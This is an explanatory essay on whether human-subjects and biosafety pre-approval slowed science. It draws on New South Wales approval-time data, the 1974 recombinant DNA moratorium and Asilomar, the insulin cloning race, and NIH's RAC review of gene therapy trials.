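# Did Biosafety and Human-Subjects Pre-Approval Slow Scientific Research?

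## What prior review is and how its delay is measured

Prior review is a rule that a study may not begin, or may not receive funding, until a body other than the researcher has approved it. Most scientific work does not need this approval. Since the 1970s the main exceptions have been research on human participants and laboratory research on pathogens and genetically modified organisms. Many researchers who must apply for approval support the review but complain that it slows them down. Whether it does, and by how much, depends on which kind of delay one means, and people who quote figures often switch from one kind to another.

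### Two families of review

Human-subjects review protects the people who take part in a study. In the United States it rests mainly on the Common Rule, a regulation that many federal departments share. Under the revised rule (Department of Health and Human Services, *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018), an institutional review board (IRB) must approve federally supported research before it starts, unless the study is exempt or has a waiver. The board has at least five members, including one whose main concerns are nonscientific and one with no other tie to the institution. It must find that the study keeps risks to participants as low as sound design allows, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge, and that participants will give informed consent. Research ethics committees do the same job in Britain and the European Union, as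 do human research ethics committees in Australia.

The Common Rule also limits what the board may weigh. The board should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study yields, such as effects on public policy, even if those effects are troubling for people outside the study.

Biosafety review, by contrast, mainly protects laboratory staff and the public. In the United States it is based on the NIH Guidelines, which the National Institutes of Health (NIH) first issued in 1976 for work with recombinant DNA, meaning DNA joined from different sources. In the April 2024 edition, NIH sorts microbes into four risk groups, from those not associated with disease in healthy adults to those likely to cause serious or lethal disease that usually can't be treated. It pairs these with four biosafety levels, which are combinations of working practice, equipment and building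 design. An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) at the university or company reviews the researcher's risk assessment and proposed level. NIH now plans to replace the Guidelines. Under its draft policy, published as NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the committee would have to look for risks to staff, public health and the environment, and include at least two outside members to represent the surrounding community.

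Some projects need both kinds of review. A trial that puts engineered genes into patients needs the biosafety committee's approval and every other approval that applies, so it can wait on two committees, one after the other or at the same time.

### Forms of control, and who imposes them

A moratorium halts a whole class of experiments or the funding for them. Biologists paused some recombinant DNA work in the mid-1970s, and the US government stopped funding certain pathogen experiments in 2014 and again in 2025. Under case-by-case approval, each study can start once reviewers approve it. Under notification, the researcher can start as soon as they tell the committee, so there is no wait. An exempt study falls outside the rule, though someone may still have to confirm that it qualifies.

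One rulebook can hold most of these at once. The NIH Guidelines have six categories:

- Giving a microbe resistance to a drug, where it isn't known to acquire that resistance naturally and where this could weaken control of a disease, needs approval from both the NIH Director and the local committee. NIH must also publish the proposal for at least 15 days of public comment, which puts a floor under the delay.
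- Cloning genes for the most potent toxins needs clearance from an NIH office as well as the local committee.
- Gene transfer into human participants needs the local committee plus whatever other approvals apply.
- A broad class of other work, including most genetic modification of disease-causing microbes, needs only the local committee.
- A further class needs notification at the start.
- The rest is exempt.

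The Guidelines also define research as starting when the molecules go into an organism, cell or virus. A laboratory can plan the experiment and order its materials while the application is pending, so that part of the wait causes little delay.

Research with human participants has three levels of review. Full-board review requires a majority vote at a convened meeting. In expedited review, the chair or one or more experienced members can approve a study or ask for changes, but cannot reject it. Expedited review is open to listed kinds of minimal-risk research, meaning research whose foreseeable harm or discomfort is no greater than people encounter in daily life or routine examinations. Exempt research, including many surveys and interviews, needs at most an administrative determination, except for a few categories that require a limited IRB check.

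Biosafety committees have had no such intermediate level of review. The current NIH Guidelines do not permit delegated review, in which one member or a few approve a project for the whole committee (NIH 2026). NIH's draft rules would allow it for lower-risk work, such as experiments with well-characterized cell lines. NIH set October 19, 2026 as the deadline for comments on the draft.

Funders, governments and research institutions can each require prior review. A funder can make review a condition of its money. An institution that takes NIH money for recombinant research, for example, must apply the NIH Guidelines to all such research on its premises, whoever pays for it, or risk losing the NIH funds. A company that takes no such money is not bound by this condition. A legislature or regulator can impose review by law, sometimes with a deadline for the reviewers too. An institution can also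 add its own review step, as hospitals do when they require a separate sign-off before a trial opens at their site.

### What the clock counts

New South Wales, the Australian state that includes Sydney, has unusually detailed figures. The NSW Office for Health and Medical Research's *Health and Medical Research Governance Project* (2013), a discussion paper on reforming approvals, drew on a state database with a start/stop clock. Staff stop the clock when they send the researcher questions and restart it when the answers arrive, an interval called a clock stop. In 2012, applications that needed full ethics review took 77 days on average, of which 45 were with the committee and 32 with the researchers.

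| Average days, New South Wales | Applications | Total | With committee or office | With researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ethics review, 2012 | 646 | 77 | 45 | 32 |
| Low-risk ethics review, 2012 | 668 | 32 | 24 | 9 |
| Site authorization, 2012 | 1,231 | 36 | 23 | 13 |
| Full ethics review, July–September 2021 | 304 | 75 | 26 | 49 |

(The parts of the low-risk row overshoot the total by a day, presumably through rounding.)

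The delay is 77 days in total time and 45 on the stopped clock. Both figures are honest, but a committee defending its record will prefer 45, while a researcher waiting to recruit patients has lost 77. The choice matters more when the measure becomes a target. Until mid-2021, New South Wales judged its committees on whether they finished within 45 days on the stopped clock. In the first quarter of 2021, 83% of applications met that target, but only 51% were through within 90 days of total time, according to the NSW Office for Health and Medical Research's *Metrics Activity Report for NSW PHOs* (2023). The children's hospital network in Sydney met the 45-day target for all 21 of its applications but got only 10 of them through within 90 days. The state then changed the benchmark to total time.

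The table also seems to show committees getting much faster between 2012 and 2021, from 45 days to 26, while researchers slowed by almost the same amount and the total barely changed. That shift may be real, or record-keeping may have improved. The 2013 paper noted that some committees had apparently never stopped their clocks while waiting for researchers, which counts the researchers' days as the committee's. The committees' true share of the time in 2012 was therefore probably smaller than the recorded split of 45 days for committees and 32 for researchers. The later data also contain errors. One health district has an average total of 11 days, made up of 32 with the office and 13 with researchers, which cannot be right. The statewide totals are more reliable than the split, but both are averages over wide differences. In 2012 the range, apparently between committees, was 33 to 165 days.

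Even the total omits some of the time before a study can begin. *Ethics and governance metrics*, from the NSW Office for Health and Medical Research, gives the state's current definition, which counts ethics review time from the submission deadline for the first meeting to which staff assign the application. This excludes the weeks spent filling in forms and any wait before the deadline by an applicant who submitted early. Site authorization takes additional time. The two 2012 averages add up to 113 days for a study that goes through ethics review and site authorization in sequence, though they cover different sets of applications and a team can prepare both applications at once.

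### Delay from the process and delay from the requirement

Suppose a committee sends back a consent form because patients could not understand it, and the team spends three weeks writing a better one. The 32 days include those three weeks, but it is unclear whether they should count as a delay caused by review.

Critics of research ethics regulation have estimated that the delay of one heart-attack trial, ISIS-2, led to thousands of deaths. In *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, the bioethicist Hunter (2015) argues that regulation did not cause these deaths, or at least that they should not be attributed to it. He separates the time spent on procedure, such as waiting for review and re-review, from the time spent meeting ethical standards such as informed consent, which researchers ought to meet whether or not a committee is watching. Only the first counts as procedural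 delay. The same distinction applies to biosafety, where a month spent waiting for the committee is procedural delay, but a month spent fitting out a laboratory to hold the virus safely is not.

The distinction is useful but hard to apply. Researchers ought to write a readable consent form, but they might not have done so unprompted. If they wouldn't have, review did cause the three-week delay, even though the time was well spent. A historian measuring how much review slowed science would count those weeks, but they wouldn't count as time that a better-run system could save. It can also be unclear who should decide which requirements were justified. Hunter mentions an international study whose investigators thought the New Zealand ethics committee was overzealous, but he points out that one could equally say that only this committee spotted the risks. Data on approval times can't settle that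 question, and the New South Wales figures don't divide the researchers' 32 days into necessary and unnecessary work.

### From one project to a whole field

The next confusion is between delay to a project and loss of research. Cycle time, the time from starting one experiment to being able to start the next one that depends on it, is the useful quantity here. Let an experiment last *T* days and let the approval before it take *d* days. If each experiment needs the result of the one before, and nobody can apply early, then a series of *n* experiments takes *n*(*T* + *d*) days where it would have taken *nT*. Progress slows by the factor

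(*T* + *d*) / *T* = 1 + *d*/*T*.

For a three-year trial (1,095 days) with the average 77-day wait, the factor is 1,172/1,095, or about 1.07, so the work takes 7% longer. With a 165-day wait, the slow end of the 2012 range, it takes 15% longer. A three-month survey that waited the 32-day average for low-risk review would take 36% longer, even though 32 days is less than half the 77-day average. The increase depends on the ratio of *d* to *T*, so a given delay slows short experiments most, and some machine learning experiments are very short.

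The formula assumes one approval per experiment, which is often false. Under the draft NIH policy, a biosafety approval could last up to three years, with fresh approval needed only for changes that might affect the safety assessment. If one approval covers *k* successive experiments, the factor becomes 1 + *d*/(*kT*). If each experiment takes a month and each approval takes 77 days, a series with separate approvals takes more than three and a half times as long as it would without the waits. If one approval covers three years of these experiments, the increase falls back to 7%. Amendments can add some of the delay back. Under the Common Rule, a researcher may not change an approved study until the IRB has reviewed the change, except to remove an immediate hazard to participants. A project that changes often therefore needs repeated reviews, though minor changes can go through an expedited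 track.

The formula also assumes that the researcher is idle during *d*. Hunter finds this implausible because scientists waiting for one approval will be running another project or writing the next proposal. Over a few years, a laboratory with several projects may finish nearly as many as it would have without review. It loses the hours spent on paperwork, and each result still arrives *d* days late, but the delays don't accumulate. Ten independent trials each finish 77 days late, while the last of ten trials run in strict sequence finishes 770 days late. Hunter presumes that researchers behave this way and has no data on their output. The presumption fits a large department better than a doctoral student with one study and a fixed end date.

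A field can be delayed even when its laboratories stay busy. If one group's experiment has to wait for another group's result, every scientist involved can be fully occupied while the sequence of experiments slows in full proportion to the delay at each step. Fields differ in how much of their progress depends on long chains like this and how much comes from many independent attempts, and approval records don't show the proportion. A moratorium, unlike the review of individual projects, stops every project in a class at once, so scientists can switch to other work only by leaving the subject.

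### What would count as evidence

Estimating how much review slowed research requires comparing reviewed work with similar work that went ahead without review, not just counting the days spent in review. The comparison might be between the same kind of experiment before and after a rule took effect, or between work that a rule covers and work that it doesn't, such as experiments at institutions with and without NIH money. Such comparisons are rare, and each kind has a weakness. A new rule usually covers all the work of its kind from the same day, so its effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that changed that year. Exempt studies are exempt because they are less risky, and they would probably have been quicker anyway.

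Silberman and Kahn (2011) searched for all the primary data on the time and money IRB review takes and the restrictions it places on research, and counted these as burdensome only when they added nothing to participants' protection. They found 52 studies, which were enough to conclude that a burden exists but too limited for a valid estimate of its size. Some of the studies compared boards that had received identical protocols, and the boards sometimes asked for different and even conflicting revisions. These comparisons had no unreviewed group, but they still provide some evidence about procedural delay, because contradictory revisions cannot all have been necessary. Silberman and Kahn thought the evidence was good enough only for research at several centres, where review by several local boards is likely to be burdensome. They also noted that the United States had no national mechanism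 for collecting such data.

Approval records also omit studies that never reached approval, and better timekeeping would not fix this. The 2021 New South Wales averages cover only studies that a committee approved during the quarter, so they exclude applications that researchers withdrew in frustration and studies that nobody bothered to propose.

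## Recombinant DNA: the 1974 moratorium and the NIH guidelines

Recombinant DNA research allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Until July 1974, a biologist who wanted to join DNA from two species and grow the result in bacteria didn't need permission. Two years later, a biologist in an NIH-funded laboratory had to follow rules that covered, among other things, the air pressure in the room and the strain of bacteria. The comparison is rough because the technique was little more than a year old when the restrictions began, and nobody knows how fast the field would have moved without them.

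### The objection to Berg's experiment

In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was preparing to combine bacterial DNA with the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put SV40 genes into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, so that the bacteria would copy them for study. She described the plan that June in a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg on June 28 to object that a gut bacterium might spread a cancer-causing gene among people. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he couldn't rule it out. After asking other scientists, he postponed putting the SV40 genes into *E. coli* that autumn, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Donald Fredrickson, who directed NIH during most of the controversy that followed.

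Only one laboratory paused, and no rule required it to. In *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the historian Yi (2025) traces how the pause affected the people involved. In June 1972 Mertz found an easy way to join SV40 DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. At a meeting that August, someone asked whether she had put the product into bacteria, and she said she had sterilized it instead. In March 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used the same joining method on bacterial genes, with no tumour virus, and got *E. coli* to copy them. By October they and John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had copied frog DNA the same way.

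If Mertz's experiment would have worked, Berg's caution delayed the first cloning of a gene by about nine months. The delay was a small loss for the field, but it meant that Mertz lost the discovery to Cohen and Boyer, who also got the patent.

### The moratorium and the Asilomar conference

After Boyer described the new method at a conference in June 1973, the scientists there voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into its hazards. The Academy turned to Berg, and on July 18, 1974 his committee asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment until they understood the risks better or had ways to contain them. One type would give a strain of bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The committee only advised researchers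 to weigh carefully any experiment with ordinary animal DNA, so work like the frog cloning could go on.

The request had no legal force, but Grace (2015) concludes in the case study *The Asilomar Conference* that everyone seems to have observed it. Some scientists stopped work already under way. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, pledged to drop his plasmid experiments and sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions. The British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson protested because the version printed in *Nature* was missing a word and appeared to ban research he had done for years.

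About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from February 24 to 27, 1975, to decide whether and how to resume the research. On the last morning they agreed overwhelmingly that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over". A longer provisional statement on the safeguards passed with four or five votes against. James Watson, who had signed the original request, now wanted the moratorium to end without the strict categories a working group had drawn up. Joshua Lederberg feared that the recommendations would become legislation, and Cohen refused to support a text he had not seen. The next day NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) met for the first time and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

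The moratorium lasted 224 days. It is the best known of the three periods of restriction, but it was also the shortest.

| Period | Length | What held research back |
|---|---|---|
| July 1974 to February 1975 | 7 months | Voluntary halt to two types of experiment |
| February 1975 to July 1976 | 16 months | Interim rules, while NIH and the RAC wrote permanent ones |
| July 1976 to the end of 1978 | About 2½ years | First NIH Guidelines, without substantive relaxation |

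During the 16 months of interim rules, most experiments were allowed again, but the Asilomar scheme assigned many experiments on animal DNA to high-containment laboratories, which were scarce. Scientists returned from California and argued with their universities for new ones. The delay came more from construction and funding than from committee review, and nobody could say in 1975 whether the experiments needed that containment.

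### How the Guidelines assigned containment

NIH's guidelines of July 1976 assigned each type of experiment two containment levels, one for the room and one for the organism. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes them.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating aerosols |
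| P3 | The whole laboratory under negative air pressure, so that air leaks in and not out |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving, as for the most dangerous known pathogens |
| EK1 | The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which is unlikely to colonize the human bowel |
| EK2 | K-12 altered so that on average about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory |
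| EK3 | An EK2 organism whose safety researchers have checked by feeding it to animals |

To find the levels, a researcher first identified the class of experiment. In a "shotgun" experiment, the researcher cut up an organism's whole DNA and put the unsorted pieces into *E. coli*. Other experiments moved genes from viruses, plasmids or organelles (the small working parts of a cell) into *E. coli*, or used an animal virus as the carrier. The levels then depended heavily on the source of the DNA. At Asilomar, the working group on animal DNA had put all shotgun experiments in the highest hazard class, because an unsorted piece might contain a hidden virus or a gene for a toxin. The group was most suspicious of DNA from mammals, which it thought most likely to carry something that infects people.

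A gene's containment level therefore depended more on how closely the organism it came from was related to humans than on what the gene did. Work with the gene for human insulin, a hormone that diabetics take every day, required a P4 laboratory. Critics on the other side objected to the ranking too. *Current Opinion*, a statement by the activist scientists' group Science for the People, called the division into "higher" and "lower" organisms subjective and said that no experiment had measured the risk behind it. If the ranking was wrong, the supposedly safer experiments were going ahead with too few barriers.

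Vectors, the carriers for the DNA, needed their own approval. The RAC first approved a vector, and the NIH director then certified it. One certification served every laboratory in the country, but this also meant that all of them could be left waiting for it.

### The race to clone insulin

After Asilomar, several groups raced to clone the insulin gene, which could let bacteria make the hormone for diabetics. Howard Goodman and William Rutter ran the UCSF effort, Walter Gilbert led a group at Harvard, and Boyer pursued insulin through Genentech, the company he had founded in April 1976 with the investor Robert Swanson. The race is the best place to look for weeks lost to the rules, because historians have dated its steps closely.

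Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher at UCSF, cloned rat insulin DNA between January 16 and March 3, 1977, using the vector pBR322 from Boyer's laboratory. The RAC had approved pBR322 in mid-January, but the NIH director had not certified it, and Ullrich had mistaken approval for certification. Accounts differ on when the group learned that the vector was not certified. Yi, citing UCSF's later report to NIH, gives February 4 and adds that the scientists kept working with the clones afterwards. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, gives March 1. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on March 19. He cloned the gene again after NIH certified another vector, pMB9, on April 18. Rutter and Goodman announced the result on May 23 without mentioning the first attempt.

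If the group had obeyed the rule from the beginning, and no vector already on the list had been good enough, it would have started on April 18 instead of January 16, a delay of three months. That gap is a better measure of the delay caused by the rule than the nine weeks between the destruction of the clones and the press conference. The group had no certified vector for about a month of those nine weeks.

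Even this figure is uncertain. Yi reports a later suspicion that the published experiment did not happen as described, because the group finished it only three weeks after pMB9 was certified, whereas the first round had taken nearly seven. Practice might explain the difference. But other scientists were already wondering about the speed of the work in October 1977, when The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that a Harvard group was taking considerably longer on similar experiments. If the suspicion was right, three months is too low, because a group that kept the rules would have finished after May.

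The safety gain from those months is also doubtful. Cook-Deegan describes the replacement vector as technically inferior to pBR322 and less safe. NIH certified pBR322 in early July 1977, almost six months after the RAC had approved it. The wait for certification therefore delayed the experiment and led the researchers to use the worse vector.

Slow procedures probably didn't encourage scientists to respect the rules either. An observer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory in this period wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules", though she attributed the attitude to intense competition among young scientists.

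Boyer was reluctant to work in a P4 laboratory, which human insulin DNA would have required, so he turned to synthetic DNA. The strict levels existed because natural DNA might carry unknown fragments, and DNA that chemists built from scratch had none. In February 1977 he arranged for Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles, to synthesize an insulin gene. They tried the method first on somatostatin, a smaller hormone, and announced success in December 1977. By September 1978 Genentech had produced human insulin in bacteria, and the drug company Eli Lilly had signed a contract. Riggs later recalled that the recombinant DNA controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". The insulin became the first commercial health care product made with recombinant DNA technology, according to *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983).

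Gilbert's group at Harvard did worst. The dispute over recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts, hindered its work, and it eventually worked in a P4 laboratory in Britain, where it cloned only rat genes. Yi gives no figure for the time lost.

Yi argues that without Asilomar somebody else might have won the race to make human insulin. That seems right, but insulin would not necessarily have come much sooner. Genentech took about 19 months from the contract with Riggs and Itakura to human insulin, and got there shortly before NIH began to relax the rules for natural animal DNA in late 1978. The detour also produced patents on artificial genes that became basic to the biotechnology industry. The rules clearly changed the route to human insulin and probably changed the winner. They could have delayed it by anything from a few months to perhaps a year or more, and the record of the race isn't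 enough to narrow that range.

### Cambridge and the local bans

The Cambridge dispute began over a laboratory that Harvard wanted to build. On June 8, 1976, the *Boston Phoenix* ran a cover story on biohazards at the university, and the argument that followed occupied the city for months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, an old opponent of Harvard, warned of a Frankenstein crawling out of the laboratory. At the city council's request, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) agreed to a moratorium on P3 experiments while an eight-citizen review board studied the question. In February 1977, the council let the work resume under standards only slightly stricter than NIH's, according to Time's *Doomsday*.

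The halt lasted at most about eight months, counting from the newspaper story. It covered only P3 work, and Harvard's new laboratory did not yet exist, so some of those months would have gone into planning and construction anyway. Several other local governments also imposed moratoria, and Berkeley and San Diego sought to regulate the research at their universities. According to the National Library of Medicine, Cambridge went beyond the national rules by requiring that oversight committees include representatives of the laboratory technicians and that everyone doing the work receive specific safety training. These requirements should not have delayed experiments for long.

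Historians returned to these local rules around the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar in 2025. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, the MIT historian Scheffler follows them into the biotechnology industry that later grew up around Boston. According to MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom*, he argues that the regulations helped the companies. Lenders and property developers would fund laboratories only if they could expect the work inside to remain legal, and a settled local ordinance gave them that assurance. This evidence concerns companies in later years and doesn't make up for the time Gilbert lost. But it suggests that the uncertainty before a rule can hinder research more than the rule itself, which fits Cambridge, where the dispute stopped P3 work until the ordinance allowed it to resume.

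### The experiments that would have measured the risk

In the preface to his memoir, *The Recombinant DNA Controversy*, Fredrickson writes that the Asilomar rules "paradoxically hobbled" the effort to find out how dangerous the research was. Testing whether bacteria with foreign DNA can harm an animal requires making such bacteria and exposing an animal to them. The scientists who wrote the rules had to rank experiments by suspected danger, so the experiments that would test the worst suspicions faced the tightest restrictions.

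The polyoma experiment, which NIH scientists planned in 1976 and 1977, is the standard case. Polyoma is a virus that causes tumours in mice. The scientists wanted to put its DNA into *E. coli*, give the bacteria to mice, and see whether the mice caught the virus. This came close to a direct test of Pollack's worry of 1971, with mice in place of people. But joining the DNA of an animal virus to a plasmid was one of the two things that Berg's committee had asked scientists not to do in 1974, and under the Guidelines the experiment needed P4 containment, which very few laboratories in the world could offer. The results came out in 1979, and mice that had eaten the bacteria did not become infected. About four and a half years passed between the call for a moratorium and a direct test of one of the main fears behind it.

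The wait could have been shorter without anyone taking more risk. In 1974 nobody knew how the test would turn out, so it was reasonable to run it in a P4 laboratory. But the rules gave no priority to experiments that would show whether the rules were necessary. Such experiments have an unusually strong claim to scarce containment space, because their results can free hundreds of other experiments from the same restrictions.

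Some of the evidence was available before the polyoma results. At Asilomar, Anderson and his colleague William Smith presented experiments showing that *E. coli* K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. One working group's report also included calculations on the danger from K-12. According to Fredrickson, the debate moved too fast for the participants to take these in. A 1977 conference at Falmouth went over similar ground and dismissed the idea that K-12 could turn into a dangerous gut pathogen as a serious hazard. The rules still did not change substantively until the end of 1978, so for at least a year the delay was no longer due to a lack of knowledge.

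### Why the rules were slow to change

LeRoy Walters, a Georgetown bioethicist who served three terms on the RAC, blames that lag more than the original strictness. In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, he suggests that the main fault from 1976 to 1978 may have been the lack of a clearly stated process for revising the Guidelines promptly. Without one, he writes, a proposal to change the rules could look like an attempt to break them.

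The dates mostly support Walters, although other accounts seem to contradict him. The National Library of Medicine notes that the Guidelines contained a provision for amendment, and Grace describes them as flexible rules that relaxed quickly as fears subsided. But a provision for amendment doesn't settle who should propose a change, what evidence would be enough, or when the committee must answer, and the RAC struggled with the revision for two and a half years. Grace's description fits the early 1980s much better than the 1970s.

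Politics may also have slowed the revision. In March 1977 Congress had two bills before it to regulate the research, and fourteen more followed over the next few years. Observers assumed that some law would pass, though none did. Walters thinks that this threat, and an activist Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare above NIH, may have contributed to the delay. An agency would understandably hesitate to loosen its rules while legislators were asking whether they were strict enough. Much of the work also fell on one person. Fredrickson, who had to certify the vectors, later estimated that recombinant DNA took at least half of his time from 1976 to 1978, while he was also running NIH.

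Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist, had co-signed the letter that brought in the Academy in 1973 and had helped organize Asilomar. By the beginning of 1979 even she was complaining that NIH was relaxing the Guidelines too slowly and that the RAC was coming to resemble a "ponderous" regulatory agency.

NIH had just relaxed the Guidelines for the first time, at the end of 1978. One reason was the discovery that animal genes contain interruptions, known as introns, which bacteria cannot process. Bacteria were therefore unlikely to make working proteins from natural animal genes, including dangerous ones. Walters mentions a further delay in 1980. That year and the next, some of the Asilomar organizers were among those who proposed abolishing the RAC and making the Guidelines a voluntary code. NIH kept both but relaxed the rules further, and by about 1982 it had handed most of the remaining oversight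 to local institutions. The RAC soon moved on to gene therapy.

### How much time the field lost

Walters puts the total setback from Asilomar and the RAC at two or three years "at the most". People often repeat the figure, but he gives no calculation, and as a former member of the RAC he was judging a body he admired. Opponents of the rules would be more likely to give a higher figure, but they seem to have left objections and no estimate. At an earlier Asilomar meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses, in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale warned that safety precautions would reduce the number of grants and lengthen the time needed to control cancer, but he did not say by how much. The National Library of Medicine says the moratorium slowed progress "briefly", which is fair for the seven months it lasted but leaves out the four years after it.

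Walters's figure of two to three years lost implies a large slowdown. About four and a half years passed between the call for a moratorium and the first real relaxation of the guidelines. To lose two years in that time, the field would have had to work at a little over half its normal speed throughout, and to lose three, at a third. If the loss is spread over the whole period to 1982, the field would have had to work at between 60 and 73 percent of normal speed.

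Biologists' progress under the rules makes the slower speeds hard to believe for the field as a whole. In 1973 they could clone genes from bacteria and frogs. By September 1978 they had cloned two rat hormone genes and had bacteria making human insulin, and the one delay in that sequence with firm dates, at UCSF, was about three months. In tumour virus research, however, the 1974 moratorium completely stopped the central experiment, which Berg's laboratory had already given up in 1971, and the polyoma test had to wait until 1979. A loss of two or three years is plausible for that kind of work, and perhaps even low. It is probably too high as an average for all recombinant DNA research, so Walters's "at the most" should be taken literally.

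A firmer answer would require a comparison group of scientists who worked without the restrictions, and none existed. The moratorium was worldwide. As far as Walters could tell, other industrial countries relaxed their rules at roughly the same pace as the United States. Private companies were free to ignore the NIH Guidelines, but Grace finds that they followed them. The nearest exception is Genentech, which used synthetic DNA that was not subject to the strictest containment rules and was the first to produce human insulin. But its work also depended on a new chemical method that the other groups did not have, so we can't tell how much of its lead came from lighter rules.

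## Gene therapy review at NIH and local biosafety committees

When the RAC took up gene therapy, it reviewed proposed trials in public, one at a time, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed the same trials in private. The RAC's review ended in 2019. The local committees that took over the review of most laboratory experiments still operate, and NIH is now rewriting their rules.

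### How the RAC came to review gene therapy

In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to use recombinant DNA to treat two patients with thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder. One patient was in Israel and the other in Italy. He went abroad to avoid review by the RAC, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research* (2014). The attempt failed. NIH found that he had broken both its recombinant DNA rules and federal rules on human subjects, and it imposed penalties that affected his grants for the next three years.

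Two years later a presidential commission on bioethics suggested that a revised RAC might oversee gene therapy. The RAC agreed to review each trial. A working group under LeRoy Walters, the bioethicist who later estimated the setback from Asilomar, wrote the guidance. Researchers had to answer more than 100 questions about the science and ethics of their plans.

The working group finished the gene therapy rules in 1985, well before anyone submitted a trial. Researchers were not yet ready to treat patients, so the drafting delayed nobody. Biologists in the 1970s, by contrast, had to stop work while NIH wrote their rules.

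The RAC approved its first protocol in 1988, for a study that put a marker gene into patients. Approval came late because the investigators were reluctant to hand over safety data, fearing that disclosure would hurt their chances of publication. It is hard to say whether the review procedure caused this delay. Any careful reviewer would have wanted the data, but the investigators might have released it sooner to a body that met in private.

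### Two federal reviews of the same trial

FDA had 30 days to let a trial begin or put it on hold while requesting more data. It did not publicly discuss trials under review. The RAC published its correspondence with investigators and questioned them in open meetings. Each trial also needed approval from an IRB and an IBC, and a trial at several institutions could need approval from several of each.

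Many similar protocols arrived at once in the early 1990s, which strained this arrangement. NIH introduced a faster track in 1993, and in 1995 it agreed with FDA that the RAC would hold public reviews only for novel trials. In 1996 the NIH director, Harold Varmus, proposed to abolish the committee and let FDA alone approve trials. NIH argued that it had always given up oversight of recombinant DNA research as each part of the field matured. Opponents included the American Society for Microbiology, which Walters, in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, calls the world's largest life science society.

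NIH kept the RAC but took away its power to approve trials. Researchers at institutions with NIH funding for recombinant DNA work still had to submit their protocols and complete the review, which could delay a trial, but they could ignore the RAC's advice.

### How much time the RAC added

The Institute of Medicine describes the RAC's timetable as it stood in 2013 but gives no measured delays, so the added time can only be estimated from the timetable. RAC members looked at each new protocol, and the investigator learned within 15 days of submission whether the committee wanted to discuss it in public. If so, the trial went to one of the committee's quarterly meetings. The review ended when the investigator received a letter with the findings.

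If protocols arrived evenly through the year, an investigator whose trial went to a public meeting would have waited about 60 days on average, 15 for the decision and 45 for the meeting. The longest wait would have been about three and a half months. The letter added some time.

The RAC discussed every protocol at public meetings in 1992, 37 percent in 2002 and 20 percent in 2012. If each protocol it didn't discuss waited 15 days, the average wait at the 2012 rate comes to 24 days. Selective review could cut the average wait by more than half, even if no one worked faster. These estimates are probably low, because a protocol selected a week before a meeting would have missed that meeting. They also exclude the time it took to answer the 100 questions.

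There were few trials. FDA received about 40 to 60 gene transfer applications a year. If the RAC received about as many, it discussed only two or three at each quarterly meeting in 2012.

The wait for a public review added to the wait for the local boards. Until 2000, the RAC held its public reviews after the IRB and IBC had finished, and from 2000 it held them first. The new order let local boards use the RAC's findings and probably saved some repeat work. Under the old order, if the RAC objected to a consent form that an IRB had approved, the researchers had to take the revised form back to the IRB.

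The delay was small compared with the time gene therapy took to produce a treatment. By 2013, 25 years after the first RAC approval, FDA had not licensed any gene therapy product, although since 1996 it had reviewed 840 applications to begin testing. A product that needed three trials in a row and lost 60 days before each would have arrived six months late, so most of the slowness must have had other causes.

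The RAC blocked some research completely. It would not accept protocols for gene transfer into a fetus or for changes that a patient's children could inherit, so in practice NIH did not fund such work. Figures for review time do not reflect this policy.

### Jesse Gelsinger and the end of national review

In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, a relatively healthy volunteer, died in a University of Pennsylvania trial of gene therapy for an inherited metabolic disorder. NIH had taken away the RAC's power to approve trials three years earlier, so a reader might suspect that the weaker review was to blame.

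The investigations mainly found failures that occurred after the trial began, in the reporting of serious adverse events and in FDA's sharing of information with NIH and the RAC. They also found conflicts of interest among the investigators, which a stricter review beforehand might have caught. But even a long review of the protocol can't take into account side effects that appear only after a trial starts.

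NIH responded in part by improving monitoring. Its *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects* describes a working group that spent four months in 2000 on the agency's oversight of gene transfer trials. In 2004 NIH and FDA opened a shared database, partly because many investigators had been sending adverse event reports to FDA but not to NIH. A board of RAC members also met every quarter to look for dangerous patterns across trials. This monitoring takes researchers' time, but new trials don't have to wait for it.

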